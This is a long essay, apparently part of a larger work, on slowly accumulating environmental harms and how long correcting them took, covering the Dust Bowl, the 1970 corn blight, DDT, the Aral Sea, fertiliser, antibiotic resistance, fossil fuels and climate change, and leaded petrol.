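From the late nineteenth century, American farmers ploughed up more and more of the grassland on the Plains. Severe drought killed their crops in the 1930s, leaving nothing to hold the soil down, and wind carried it off in storms that reached the East Coast. Many areas had lost more than 75% of their topsoil by the 1940s. Individual farmers had too little reason to prevent this, because keeping a field under grass or stubble mostly protected their neighbours.

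The federal government set up the Soil Conservation Service in 1935. Its staff showed farmers how to plough along the contours of a slope, leave crop residue on the ground and turn wheat fields into pasture. The Dust Bowl ended after 1938, but it is unclear how much the service helped. Hornbeck (2012), in *The Enduring Impact of the American Dust Bowl*, attributes the end to wetter weather and the return of plant cover.

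Hornbeck compared badly eroded counties with lightly eroded ones in the same state that had been similar before the 1930s. Between 1930 and 1940, land values fell by 30% more in high-erosion counties and by 17% more in medium-erosion ones. These prices also contain information about recovery, because buyers pay for the income they expect land to produce. Suppose that an acre earns π₁ a year just after the erosion and π₂ a year once farmers have had T years to adapt. In Hornbeck's model its price is then

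V = [(1 − β^T) π₁ + β^T π₂] / (1 − β)

where β is the value today of a dollar of income next year. If buyers had expected adaptation to restore most of the income, land prices would have fallen by a much smaller percentage than farm revenue. Hornbeck compared the two declines, and also tracked how long revenue stayed low. By both methods, farmers' adjustments recovered less than 25% of the initial loss.

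Through the 1950s, farmers in the eroded counties hardly shifted from wheat to hay or from crops to pasture, although government advisers recommended both. Lack of credit seems to be part of the reason. People left instead, and others stopped moving in. *Dust Bowl Migrants*, Hornbeck's later work on those who left, finds a surprisingly small effect on their wages in 1939.

Studies disagree on whether the Dust Bowl did lasting harm to health. Arthi (2014), in *The dust was long in settling*, found more poverty and disability among adults who had lived through it as children, especially those exposed before birth. Cutler, Miller and Norton, whom Hornbeck cites, detected no later effect on health in people exposed before birth to the region's crop failures. Both results could be right, because crop failure is a different measure of exposure from dust and lost income together.

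The Dust Bowl was costly misdirection for the country rather than catastrophe, since farm revenue on the Plains as a whole has generally risen since 1940. It was close to catastrophe for the worst-hit counties, because better farming methods could protect the remaining soil but not replace what had blown away.

### The corn blight of 1970

Hybrid corn comes from crossing two inbred lines, and the seed parent must not fertilise itself. Seed companies used to pay crews to remove its pollen-bearing tassels by hand. In the 1960s they avoided this work by using plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which stops a plant from making working pollen. The trait is carried outside the cell nucleus and inherited through the mother, so hybrids with otherwise varied ancestry all had it. By 1970 it was in an estimated 85–90% of American corn.

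A fungus then appeared that was exceptionally damaging to plants with this trait. The disease it caused, southern corn leaf blight, spread from Florida to Minnesota in a single season. Pataky (2020), a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, blames it for most of a 16% fall in the average yield and more than $1 billion in losses. He traces the weakness to a series of technical changes, each solving a specific production problem. This is a very good example of drift, because the uniformity came from many sensible decisions and no company had chosen it for the whole crop.

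Researchers and seed companies corrected the problem very quickly. By late summer, while the disease was still spreading, researchers had worked out the cause and a likely remedy. Seed companies went back to ordinary corn and hand detasselling. They could do this because they still had ordinary corn and needed only one cycle of seed production to multiply it. Two years after the epidemic, the average yield was 10% above the previous record.

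Sources disagree about whether anyone should have seen the danger. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* rejects the textbook story of a grievous error by breeders and calls the epidemic an unusual and unlucky result of a useful advance. That is fair about the breeders' motives, but scientists had discovered the mutant fungus in the Philippines in 1961, eight years before it reached the Corn Belt, according to Bruns (2017) in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* adds that in the spring of 1970 the Illinois researcher Art Hooker warned in writing about the crop's uniformity. The timing was bad luck, but the losses were so large because nearly the whole crop shared one trait.

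The underlying uniformity remained after the fix. A 1972 report warned that other major crops were vulnerable too, and a later committee of the National Academies worried that farmers were planting the products of a few breeding programmes across entire continents. A worldwide epidemic in wheat or rice would be far harder to recover from than one bad corn harvest in a rich country.

### DDT and the bald eagle

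DDT is a cheap synthetic insecticide that farmers used in enormous quantities after 1945. It breaks down slowly and builds up along the food chain, so fish-eating birds and birds of prey received the highest doses. DDT thinned their eggshells, and many eggs broke before hatching.

The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. *America's Bald Eagle Population Continues to Soar* (U.S. Department of the Interior, 2021) reports that the lower 48 states had 417 known nesting pairs of bald eagles in 1963 and more than 71,400 at the time of publication. The 1963 figure covers only known nests, so the true increase is probably somewhat smaller, but it is certainly very large.

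Legal protection of nests and habitat from human disturbance also helped, as American Bird Conservancy's *Bald Eagle, the Ultimate Endangered Species Act Success Story* stresses. Most species that pesticides harm are not national symbols and get much less help.

Farmers also replaced DDT with other insecticides, many of which break down faster but are more immediately poisonous to the people who spray them, so part of the harm moved from birds to farm workers. Some countries still spray DDT indoors against malaria, where the case for it is much stronger than it was on cotton. Old residues remain in soil and sediment, but the eagles' return shows that a population can recover within decades once people remove the cause of its decline, if enough animals are left to breed.

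### Was the Aral Sea a case of drift?

In 1960 the Aral Sea, between what are now Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was the world's fourth-largest lake by area. The Amu Darya and Syr Darya rivers fed it. Between 1939 and the early 1960s, Soviet canal builders diverted massive amounts of water from these rivers to cotton fields, as Siegelbaum describes in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*. The sea has since lost around nine-tenths of its area.

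Soviet central planners foresaw that the Aral Sea would dry up, weighed that loss against the benefit and went ahead, so this was not drift in any ordinary sense. National Geographic's *A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'* traces the plan to a decree of 1918 and says that Soviet experts considered the sea worth sacrificing to make the desert bloom. According to *Disaster by Design* (2012), planners knew the sea would be lost, and a cost–benefit analysis found its fishery worth a fraction of the cotton.

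Accounts differ on how much else the planners foresaw. *Disaster by Design* includes the spread of desert and salt among the consequences they understood. Resources' *The Disappearing Aral Sea* says they expected damage to the sea but not the huge dust storms, the falling farm productivity, or the sharp rise in illness and death. Both could be true if the planners knowingly chose to lose the sea and expected salty desert in its place, but did not foresee that wind would carry the salt onto farms and into people's lungs.

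Their persistence looks more like reverse adaptation. The losses were evident by the mid-1960s, yet *Asia's Environments* (2021) reports that planners kept adding cotton land well into the 1980s. By then the region's farming existed to deliver ever-larger quotas of cotton. Officials had built the canals to make the region prosper, but they kept meeting the quota even as irrigation ruined the land and harmed the people living on it. The quota did not account for damage to the sea, just as production quotas in Soviet factories did not account for air pollution.

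The Aral Sea is therefore better treated as evidence that steering can fail too, when the people in control pursue a narrow goal and those who suffer cannot stop them. A count of how often drift ends in disaster should not include it as a simple example.

Kazakhstan has saved a small part of the Aral Sea. In 2005 it completed a dam that keeps the Syr Darya's water in the northern basin, where the level rose, the water became less salty and fishing resumed. Most of the southern basin is now desert. Central Asia has no spare river, so refilling the basin would mean taking irrigation water from farms that support tens of millions of people. The sea's shrinkage was a catastrophe for the surrounding region, and unlike the seed companies, which could go back to the old corn, the region probably can't undo the loss within a human lifetime.

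### Harms that are still building up

Nitrogen fertiliser does harm through the share that crops don't use. In 2005 the world's farms used about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen, according to Erisman et al., while people consumed only 17 million tonnes in food. About 40% of the fertiliser nitrogen that escapes turns back into harmless gas. The rest moves through air, soil and water, where one molecule can do several kinds of damage in turn. It feeds algal blooms, displaces plants adapted to poor soil and adds to air pollution. These harms are in addition to those from farming's greenhouse gases.

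In a 2023 revision of global environmental limits, Richardson and colleagues estimated that industry and agriculture fix about 190 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, roughly three times the 62 million they considered safe. The safe level is much less certain than the total, because the damage is mostly regional. Parts of China and Europe have far too much nitrogen, while many African farmers have too little to grow a decent crop.

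This damage is largely reversible, but at very different speeds. Air pollution falls almost as soon as emissions do, and rivers can improve within years, but nitrate already in groundwater may keep seeping out for decades. Each summer, part of the Gulf of Mexico has too little oxygen for most sea life, mainly because of fertiliser that washes down the Mississippi. Between 2017 and 2025 this area varied from about 2,100 to almost 8,800 square miles, largely because of the weather, so any trend is hard to see. An American task force planned to shrink it to about 1,900 square miles by 2015, then postponed the deadline to 2035.

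Resistance to antibiotics can also fall quickly on farms, though perhaps not in hospitals. Farmers give antibiotics to healthy animals to prevent disease and, in some countries, to make them grow faster. Bacteria that survive the drugs multiply, and they or their genes can reach people through meat, water and direct contact. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project estimated that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 (range 1.00 to 1.28 million). That total includes resistance from every source, and much of it comes from treating human patients. Farms also contribute, but nobody has a reliable figure for their share.

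Denmark banned the growth promoter avoparcin in 1995. In one species of bacteria that also infects people, the proportion from Danish chickens that resisted the drug fell from about 73% to 6% in five years. In pigs, resistance hardly changed until farmers also cut back on another drug, tylosin, because the genes for resisting the two drugs sat together and using either drug preserved both. Restrictions can therefore work within a few years, but sometimes only if they cover several drugs. A resistance gene that has already spread among human infections may persist after farmers stop using the drug that favoured it.

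Soil is the slowest of the three to recover. Borrelli and colleagues estimated in 2020 that water erodes about 43 billion tonnes of soil a year worldwide, with a range of roughly 36 to 52 billion. The figure comes from a model and covers all land, not only farms. It includes soil that is moved but not lost, since much of it settles further down the same slope. Ploughed fields are among the worst sources and commonly lose soil at least ten times as fast as it forms.

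A farmer who stops ploughing or keeps the ground covered in winter can reduce erosion within a season or two. But new soil forms at perhaps a few centimetres in several centuries, so soil already lost won't be replaced on any timescale that matters to the people farming there. Fertiliser can hide the loss for a long time by keeping yields up as the soil thins.

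## Fossil energy

Cars and industrial farms both run on coal, oil and gas. These fuels supplied roughly 80% of the world's energy when Seto (2016) reviewed why economies depend on them, and NDTV's *Climate Change Must Be Declared A 'Global Health Emergency'* reports the same share a decade later. Their smoke clears within weeks once people stop burning them, but the carbon dioxide keeps the planet warm for centuries. Like topsoil loss, this warming persists after its cause stops, but it affects every country at once.

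### How fossil fuels became hard to leave

Lock-in occurs when past investment, habits and rules make a technology hard to leave even when better options exist. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) argued that industrial economies became locked into fossil fuels through increasing returns to scale, which means that a technology becomes cheaper and more useful as more people adopt it. An early lead therefore tends to grow, whether or not the leading technology was the best one available.

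In electricity, for example, a utility builds a bigger coal plant and its cost per unit falls. Cheaper power leads households to buy more appliances, so demand grows. Regulators approve another plant and let the utility recover the cost from customers' bills, which makes the business safe to lend to. Universities train engineers for the industry, and towns come to depend on its jobs. Unruh called this combination of equipment and organisations a Techno-Institutional Complex. Anyone selling an alternative has to compete with all of it.

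*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong et al., 2019) estimated that the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and boilers would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if their owners ran them for a normal lifetime, though the range of the estimate was wide. That was more than the world could emit and still probably limit warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, so it could miss that target even if nobody built another coal plant.

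Unruh claimed that lock-in held back low-carbon technologies despite their apparent economic advantages. This was true of some ways of saving energy, but in 2000 solar electricity cost several times as much as power from coal, so a utility that chose coal was buying the cheaper product. The better argument is that solar's high price discouraged people from buying it, and low sales in turn helped keep the price high.

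Unruh (2002) thought that escaping carbon lock-in might require forces from outside the system. The 1973 oil crisis had already been such a force in France. The government ordered a large fleet of nuclear reactors to reduce imports, and by about 1990 they supplied three-quarters of the country's electricity. Climate had nothing to do with the decision. The build-out was fast partly because the state owned the utility and could override local opposition. French cars, however, continued to run on oil.

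### Early warnings and deliberate delay

In November 1965 the President's Science Advisory Committee gave Lyndon Johnson a broad report on pollution, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), with a 23-page appendix on carbon dioxide. Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* describes the appendix as the first official warning on the subject from scientists to policy-makers. The appendix predicted that continued burning of fossil fuels would "almost certainly cause significant changes", and that these "could be deleterious from the point of view of human beings".

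The appendix also contained a remedy, which was to scatter reflective particles over large areas of ocean so that the planet absorbed less sunlight, but it did not propose burning less fuel. In a nearly pure case of reverse adaptation, the scientists took energy use as given and looked for a way to adjust the climate to it.

The correction lag, the time from the first credible warning to effective correction, depends on which date is used for that warning. *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act* (Oreskes et al., 2023) traces the research back well before 1965, including post-war work at the Ford Motor Company. A sceptic could reasonably pick a later date, since nobody in 1965 could say with much confidence how large the warming would be. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The lag has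 not ended, and is now 61 years measured from 1965 or 47 years measured from 1979.

Fossil fuel companies had good information of their own. In 2015 journalists found memos indicating that Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its products could have "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) adds that the largest American oil and gas trade association had known of the danger since at least the 1950s, and the coal industry since at least the 1960s.

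Supran and his co-authors then compared Exxon's temperature projections with the temperatures later recorded. Company scientists had made the projections, or reported them from outside researchers, between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the test, 63–83% of the projections were accurate. The average projected warming was about 0.2°C per decade, close to what happened. The scientists had also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age.

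The company publicly exaggerated the uncertainties, criticised climate models and promoted the idea of global cooling, according to Supran's summary in PIK's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone. It is hard to see how both sets of statements could have been sincere.

It is much harder to say how many years the campaign delayed action. Exxon scientists published some of their work in journals, and from 1990 on governments had assessments from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), so no government depended on the company for the facts. American disinformation also cannot explain why China nearly tripled its coal use between 2000 and 2013, mostly with coal from state-owned mines. But the United States was the largest emitter for most of the period, and its reluctance gave other countries a reason to wait. The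 campaign has not stopped. Gândul's *Raportul Lancet Countdown 2026* (2026) reports that 146 researchers, in an annual review of climate and health, still blame lobbying and disinformation by the industry and its political allies for weakening support for action.

Until about 1980, fossil energy was a case of drift, in which millions of people bought useful fuel and hardly anyone knew the consequence. After that, the drift continued and obstruction reinforced it. In a locked-in system, opponents of change can succeed by delay alone, without winning the argument, because each year of delay adds plants and pipelines that somebody will later want to protect. This partly supports Russell's comparison of the industry to a machine that outwitted humanity, though the people who approved those public statements had a choice.

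### Counting deaths from the smoke

Burning fuel produces fine particles called PM2.5, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. They pass deep into the lungs and raise the risk of heart disease, stroke, lung disease and cancer. Researchers can't count the resulting deaths individually, because a heart attack caused by particles looks the same as any other.

Researchers therefore estimate them. They first use satellites, ground stations and atmospheric models to work out how much PM2.5 people in each place breathe and how much of it comes from fossil fuels. Then they turn exposure into deaths with a relative risk, RR, which is the death rate among people breathing that air divided by the rate among similar people breathing clean air:

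attributable deaths = total deaths × (1 − 1/RR)

If pollution raises the risk of dying by 25%, the relative risk (RR) is 1.25 and one death in five is attributable to pollution. Because billions of people breathe polluted air, a small change in RR changes the estimated global death toll by hundreds of thousands. RR values come from studies that follow large groups of people for years. *A comprehensive review/expert statement on environmental risk factors of cardiovascular disease* describes one model, FUSION, that combines many such studies from different countries, and notes that researchers have found risks at pollution levels well below the European guideline limits.

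Estimates of the deaths avoidable by ending fossil fuel combustion differ by a factor of about five. *Source sector and fuel contributions to ambient PM2.5 and attributable mortality* gives 1.05 million for 2017. Jos Lelieveld and colleagues, in a 2023 paper summarised in *Climate change and human health in the urban environment*, estimated 5.1 million a year, with a range of 3.6 to 6.3 million.

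The Lancet Countdown's estimates fall in between, but they have changed a great deal across editions. *The 2023 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* gave 1.2 million deaths for 2020, and *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* gave 2.09 million for 2021. Health Policy Watch's *Climate change is here and it's killing millions* reports 2.52 million for 2022, and NDTV reports 2.73 million a year from the 2026 edition.

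| Estimate | Deaths a year from fossil fuel air pollution |
|---|---|
| *Source sector and fuel contributions* (for 2017) | 1.05 million |
| Lancet Countdown, 2023 edition (for 2020) | 1.2 million |
| Lancet Countdown, 2024 edition (for 2021) | 2.09 million |
| Lancet Countdown, 2025 edition (for 2022) | 2.52 million |
| Lancet Countdown, 2026 edition | 2.73 million |
| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2023 | 5.1 million |

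Deaths fell from 2.25 million in 2016 to 2.09 million in 2021, according to Lancet estimates that use the risk functions researchers adopted in 2024. These functions produce higher death estimates for the same air pollution, so reading the older and newer Lancet figures as a trend would wrongly suggest that deaths had more than doubled in a few years.

The lowest and highest estimates differ for two reasons of roughly equal size. The low estimate of 1.05 million deaths was 27% of about 3.8 million deaths from all PM2.5. Lelieveld's 5.1 million was 61% of 8.3 million, a total that also includes deaths from ozone. So his team counted about twice as many pollution deaths and attributed about twice the share to fossil fuels. The totals differ largely because of the risk functions, and the shares presumably because of how each model traces particles to their source. The low estimate is probably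 too low given the newer evidence on risk, but it is still close to the number of people who die in road crashes each year. Some of these deaths are also counted among the pollution deaths in the toll from cars.

The harm from fossil fuel pollution falls quickly when the pollution is reduced. NDTV reports that reductions since 2016 have prevented roughly 323,000 deaths in at least 77 countries.

### What cheap energy bought

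World life expectancy rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 in 2023, and average income has risen more than tenfold since 1820. Industrialisation over this period ran mostly on coal and then oil, and most of the synthetic nitrogen fertiliser that helps feed nearly half of humanity is made using natural gas.

Fossil energy explains much of the rise in income but less of the rise in life expectancy. The demographer Samuel Preston found in 1975 that countries with the same income had much higher life expectancy in the 1960s than in the 1930s. He attributed only about 10–25% of the overall gain in life expectancy to rising income, and the rest to factors such as vaccines, sanitation and medical knowledge. *Your money or your life?* (Steinberger, Lamb and Sakai, 2020) reports a similar result for 70 countries between 1971 and 2014. Growth in energy use and carbon emissions closely tracked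 growth in income, but could account for only about a quarter of the improvement in life expectancy.

A defender of fossil fuels can answer that a poor agrarian world would not have made vaccines, pumped water or refrigerated food on the same scale. That seems right, and a statistical decomposition cannot rule it out. But it also means the benefit came mostly from the first units of energy. Clay, Lewis and Severnini found this pattern in *Canary in a Coal Mine*, a study of American power plants built between 1938 and 1962. New coal plants raised infant mortality mainly where most homes already had electricity. Where few homes did, the benefits of gaining power largely offset the harm from the smoke.

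The comparison also depends on what people would burn instead. Gândul reports that smoke from solid fuels burned at home, such as wood and dung, caused at least 2 million avoidable deaths in 2023. A family that switches from wood to bottled gas is almost certainly safer, even though the gas is a fossil fuel.

If smoke were the only harm from fossil fuels, the case that they were a net gain would be strong. The benefits were enormous, the deaths were terrible but declined wherever governments cleaned the air, and a country could stop the damage by changing its fuel.

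### Why the warming stays

Regaining control of emissions does not undo the warming they have already caused. In *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, Solomon and colleagues (2009) used a climate model to simulate a buildup of carbon dioxide followed by zero emissions. The simulated temperature hardly fell for at least a thousand years after emissions stopped.

The reason is easiest to see from the planet's heat budget. To a rough approximation, warming T is

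T = (F − N) / λ

where F is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, N is the heat that the ocean is still absorbing, and λ measures how much more heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. When emissions stop, the ocean and land go on absorbing some of the carbon dioxide, so F falls. That alone would cool the planet. But the ocean has also been soaking up heat, and as its depths warm it takes up less and less, so N falls too. The two changes roughly cancel, and T stays about where it was. Chemical reactions with rock eventually remove the remaining carbon dioxide, over tens of thousands of years or more.

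MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 climate models in *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (2020). Fifty years after carbon dioxide emissions stopped in the models, the average temperature change was −0.07°C, and individual models ranged from −0.36 to +0.29°C. This means that warming should more or less stop when carbon dioxide emissions do, which is better than many people expect, but it doesn't reverse.

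So peak warming depends on the total that people ever emit, and the IPCC's best estimate is about 0.45°C for each trillion tonnes. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), which covers the latest United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) report, puts five years of current emissions at about 200 billion tonnes. At the IPCC's rate, those emissions would add about 0.09°C, which agrees with UNEP's figure of about 0.1°C for every five years of delay.

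Methane is an exception. It lasts only about twelve years in the air, so cutting leaks from gas wells and coal mines would cool the planet slightly within a few decades.

The other way to lower the temperature is to remove carbon dioxide from the air. UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes this century and storing it permanently, and doubts whether anyone can remove that much. The 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* put current removal at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by forests. At that rate, removing 320 billion tonnes would take about 145 years, even if none of the forests burned. "Irreversible" is slightly too strong, because people could in principle reverse the warming, but nobody has shown that they could afford to.

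### Reefs, ice and the sea

Some losses would remain even if the temperature came back down. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by Tim Lenton and about 160 other scientists, concluded that warm-water coral reefs are already passing their tipping point, the threshold beyond which a change keeps itself going. It puts that threshold at about 1.2°C of warming, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C. Human-caused warming is now close to 1.4°C and rising by about a quarter of a degree per decade, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*.

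Corals that get too hot expel the algae that feed them and turn white. A bleached reef can recover in about ten years if the water stays cool, but heatwaves now come more often than that. Between 2023 and 2025, heat severe enough to cause bleaching reached more than 80% of the world's reef area. Some specialists don't accept that the threshold has passed. Peter Mumby, a reef ecologist at the University of Queensland, agrees that reefs are declining but points to evidence that some corals can adapt, and thinks some reefs could survive 2°C of warming. Both sides expect large losses but disagree about how much reef will be left.

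Ice sheets change more slowly but matter more in the long run. As Greenland's ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground that lies below sea level and slopes downward inland, so as the edge retreats, the sea reaches thicker ice and the ice flows faster. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) puts the warming threshold for the collapse of both ice sheets at about 1.5°C, with ranges of roughly 1°C to 3°C. Complete collapse would take many centuries and probably millennia. Greenland alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about seven metres.

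The sea has risen by more than 20 centimetres since 1900, and the yearly rise has roughly doubled since satellites began measuring it in 1993. The IPCC expects two to three metres over the next two thousand years if warming peaks at 1.5°C, and two to six metres at 2°C. A rich country could move a city in that time, but atolls would still be lost. People alive now are determining where the coast will be many centuries from now.

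### How much has been corrected

Policies in force a decade ago pointed to warming of 3–3.5°C by 2100, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). UNEP's newest report, of October 2026, gives 2.8°C, and *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) by Climate Action Tracker, an independent group of analysts, gives 2.7°C. If governments kept all their promises, including distant net-zero ones, the figure would be 2.1°C according to UNEP and 1.9°C according to Climate Action Tracker.

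Part of the fall is only better forecasting, because some of the older forecasts assumed more growth in coal than was ever likely, but part of it is real. UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions growth slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016.

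The fall in clean energy prices is more impressive than the change in policy. The cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell from about 42 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 4.3 cents in 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. BloombergNEF reports that lithium-ion battery packs fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 to $108 in 2025. Solar panels have become roughly 20% cheaper each time the world's total production doubled, and ten doublings at that rate cut the price by almost 90%.

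These are the increasing returns Unruh described, now working against fossil fuels. Germany started much of this in 2000, when it guaranteed high prices to anyone who sold solar power to the grid. Chinese manufacturers then expanded to meet the demand and drove the price down. Both Ritchie and Wildavsky could cite the result as support, because it took both deliberate government spending on the early, expensive panels and competition.

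The effects now show up in energy use as well as in prices. NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* reports that in 2025 renewables generated more electricity than coal for the first time, and clean sources met all growth in electricity demand. LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* cites a Global Carbon Budget estimate that fossil fuel emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026. Part of the expected fall comes from the war with Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz to oil tankers. The war is an outside shock of the kind Unruh had in mind, but Gândul reports that while some countries are moving to renewables faster, many others are expanding fossil fuel production.

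Climate Action Tracker's warming projection has barely moved in five years, and rose slightly in 2026, mostly because of revised data. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting warming. Cheap solar panels also do not help much without grid connections. The Energy Transitions Commission counts about 2,300 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect to American grids, and reports that grid limits forced China to waste nearly 10% of its wind and solar output.

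UNEP now considers it impossible to keep warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot. On its best pathway, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while current pledges would cut them by 11–15%. People are gaining control of annual emissions, but greenhouse gases are still accumulating in the atmosphere.

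### Catastrophe or costly misdirection

Nobody alive now is likely to see the warming reversed, because it persists. Whether fossil energy counts as a catastrophe therefore depends on how large the harm will be.

Mail & Guardian's *Climate change puts SA's young and old at greater risk* (2026), citing the latest Lancet Countdown, attributes about 370,000 heat deaths a year between 2016 and 2023 to human-caused warming. The smoke kills far more people, and warmer winters prevent some deaths from cold. But smoke deaths can fall within a few years, while heat deaths will probably rise for decades. Workers also lost an estimated $1.07 trillion in potential income to heat in 2025, about 1% of the world economy. The loss was 3.9% of output in South-East Asia and 0.2% in Europe.

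For the world as a whole, fossil energy could still prove a costly misdirection rather than a catastrophe. Warming might peak below 2°C if clean energy keeps getting cheaper. The ice sheets may respond slowly, and richer societies can build sea walls, cool their homes and breed crops that tolerate heat. Most economic projections show the average person in 2100 better off than today, even after subtracting climate damage. But averages are a poor guide here, because a gain in one country can offset the disappearance of another, and income figures leave out how much people value the reefs that would be lost.

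At 2.7°C of warming, there is a strong case for calling fossil energy a catastrophe. Nearly all reefs would very likely be lost, and the sea would very likely rise by several metres eventually. Harvests would be at serious risk in hot countries that did little to cause the problem. The climate may also be more sensitive than the central estimate, and then the same emissions would bring well over 3°C. The harm is probably already catastrophic for people who live on low atolls or depend on a reef, while most of the benefit went to people who live elsewhere or have died.

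Coal brought very large gains in its first century, when nobody knew the harm it would do, so that harm does not make fossil energy a mistake from the beginning. The slow-catastrophe reading is most convincing for the decades after about 1980, when governments knew enough to start funding alternatives but mostly didn't. Starting on solar power earlier, or building French-style nuclear programmes in more countries, would have kept most of the benefit and avoided a good part of the warming.

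Few researchers call climate change an existential threat in the strict sense, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power to shape its future. The main reason is that burning all the fossil fuel people could plausibly reach would very probably not set off the runaway warming that boiled away any oceans Venus once had. Even at extreme warming, large parts of the world would stay habitable, and survivors could farm there and rebuild. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about one in a thousand, mainly to allow for effects that scientists have missed.

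Kemp and colleagues (2022) object in *Climate Endgame* that researchers have hardly studied the worst cases. They argue that warming could do its greatest damage indirectly, by causing famine, state failure and war in several places at once. Ord also thinks warming could make other dangers worse. Tables of climate deaths would not include people killed in a nuclear war between governments under that kind of strain.

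## Leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals: how correction came and how long it took

Nobody knows yet what it will take to end the harm from fossil fuels, but governments have largely ended two smaller hazards, leaded petrol and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damage the ozone layer. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, led the development of both in the 1920s. After the first prominent warnings, countries took 96 years to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, but only 13 years to agree a treaty on CFCs.

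### The warnings of 1925

In car engines of the time, some of the fuel often ignited by itself under pressure, which made a knocking noise and wasted power. Midgley found in 1921 that adding a little tetraethyl lead to the petrol prevented this. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and the additive soon killed workers who handled it. At a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, 80% of the affected workers had convulsions and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

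Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought the public was in danger too. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech in which he predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. He was right that leaded petrol would harm the public and that people would miss the harm because it developed gradually.

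The manufacturer suspended sales, and federal health officials held a hearing that May. A committee then examined about 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, over several months. It found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. The committee warned that harm might take longer to appear and asked the government to keep studying the question, but the government left most of that work to the industry.

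### Research the industry paid for

*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* says the oil and lead industries delayed limits on lead in petrol for 50 years, largely because the lead industry was the main funder of research on lead and health. The lead industry relied on the scientists it supported to explain the results, blamed workers' poisoning on their careless habits, and insisted that airborne lead added almost nothing to what children absorbed. By the early 1970s American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year.

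The leading researcher was Robert Kehoe, medical director of the company that sold the additive. He found lead in people who lived far from traffic, and concluded that it was natural in the human body and harmless below a certain level. His argument held only if lead pollution had not reached those people.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, showed that the typical lead levels Kehoe had taken to be natural probably weren't. Patterson had used lead to measure the age of the Earth, and had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory because lead from the surroundings kept getting into his samples. He then found far more lead in surface seawater than in deep water, which suggested that most of it had arrived recently from the air. In a 1965 paper, he argued that ordinary Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people naturally would. He lost oil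 industry funding soon afterwards. He and two colleagues later drilled into old snow in Greenland and found that lead levels had risen more than 200-fold since 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940.

His measurements mattered because no unexposed population was left to compare with. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* puts pre-industrial blood lead at about 0.016 micrograms per decilitre. In a survey of American children in 1976–80, 99.8% had more than 5 micrograms per decilitre, over 300 times the pre-industrial level. Studies of such children tend to understate the harm because they can only compare children with different degrees of lead poisoning.

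Doctors also relied too much on obvious symptoms such as stomach pain and clumsiness, which usually begin at around 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* reports that American health officials once set their threshold of concern at that level. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that, among children without symptoms, those with more lead in their teeth did worse on IQ tests and behaved worse in school. The industry attacked the study because children from poorer homes often have more lead and, for other reasons, lower scores, but later research in many places found similar results.

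### How the lead came out

The United States began to phase out leaded petrol partly because of efforts to control smog. Carmakers chose catalytic converters to meet the exhaust limits that followed the Clean Air Act of 1970. Lead ruins converters, so new cars needed unleaded fuel, which gave carmakers a commercial reason to want lead removed from petrol. Separately, the new Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in petrol to protect public health. The manufacturer of the lead additive sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 1976.

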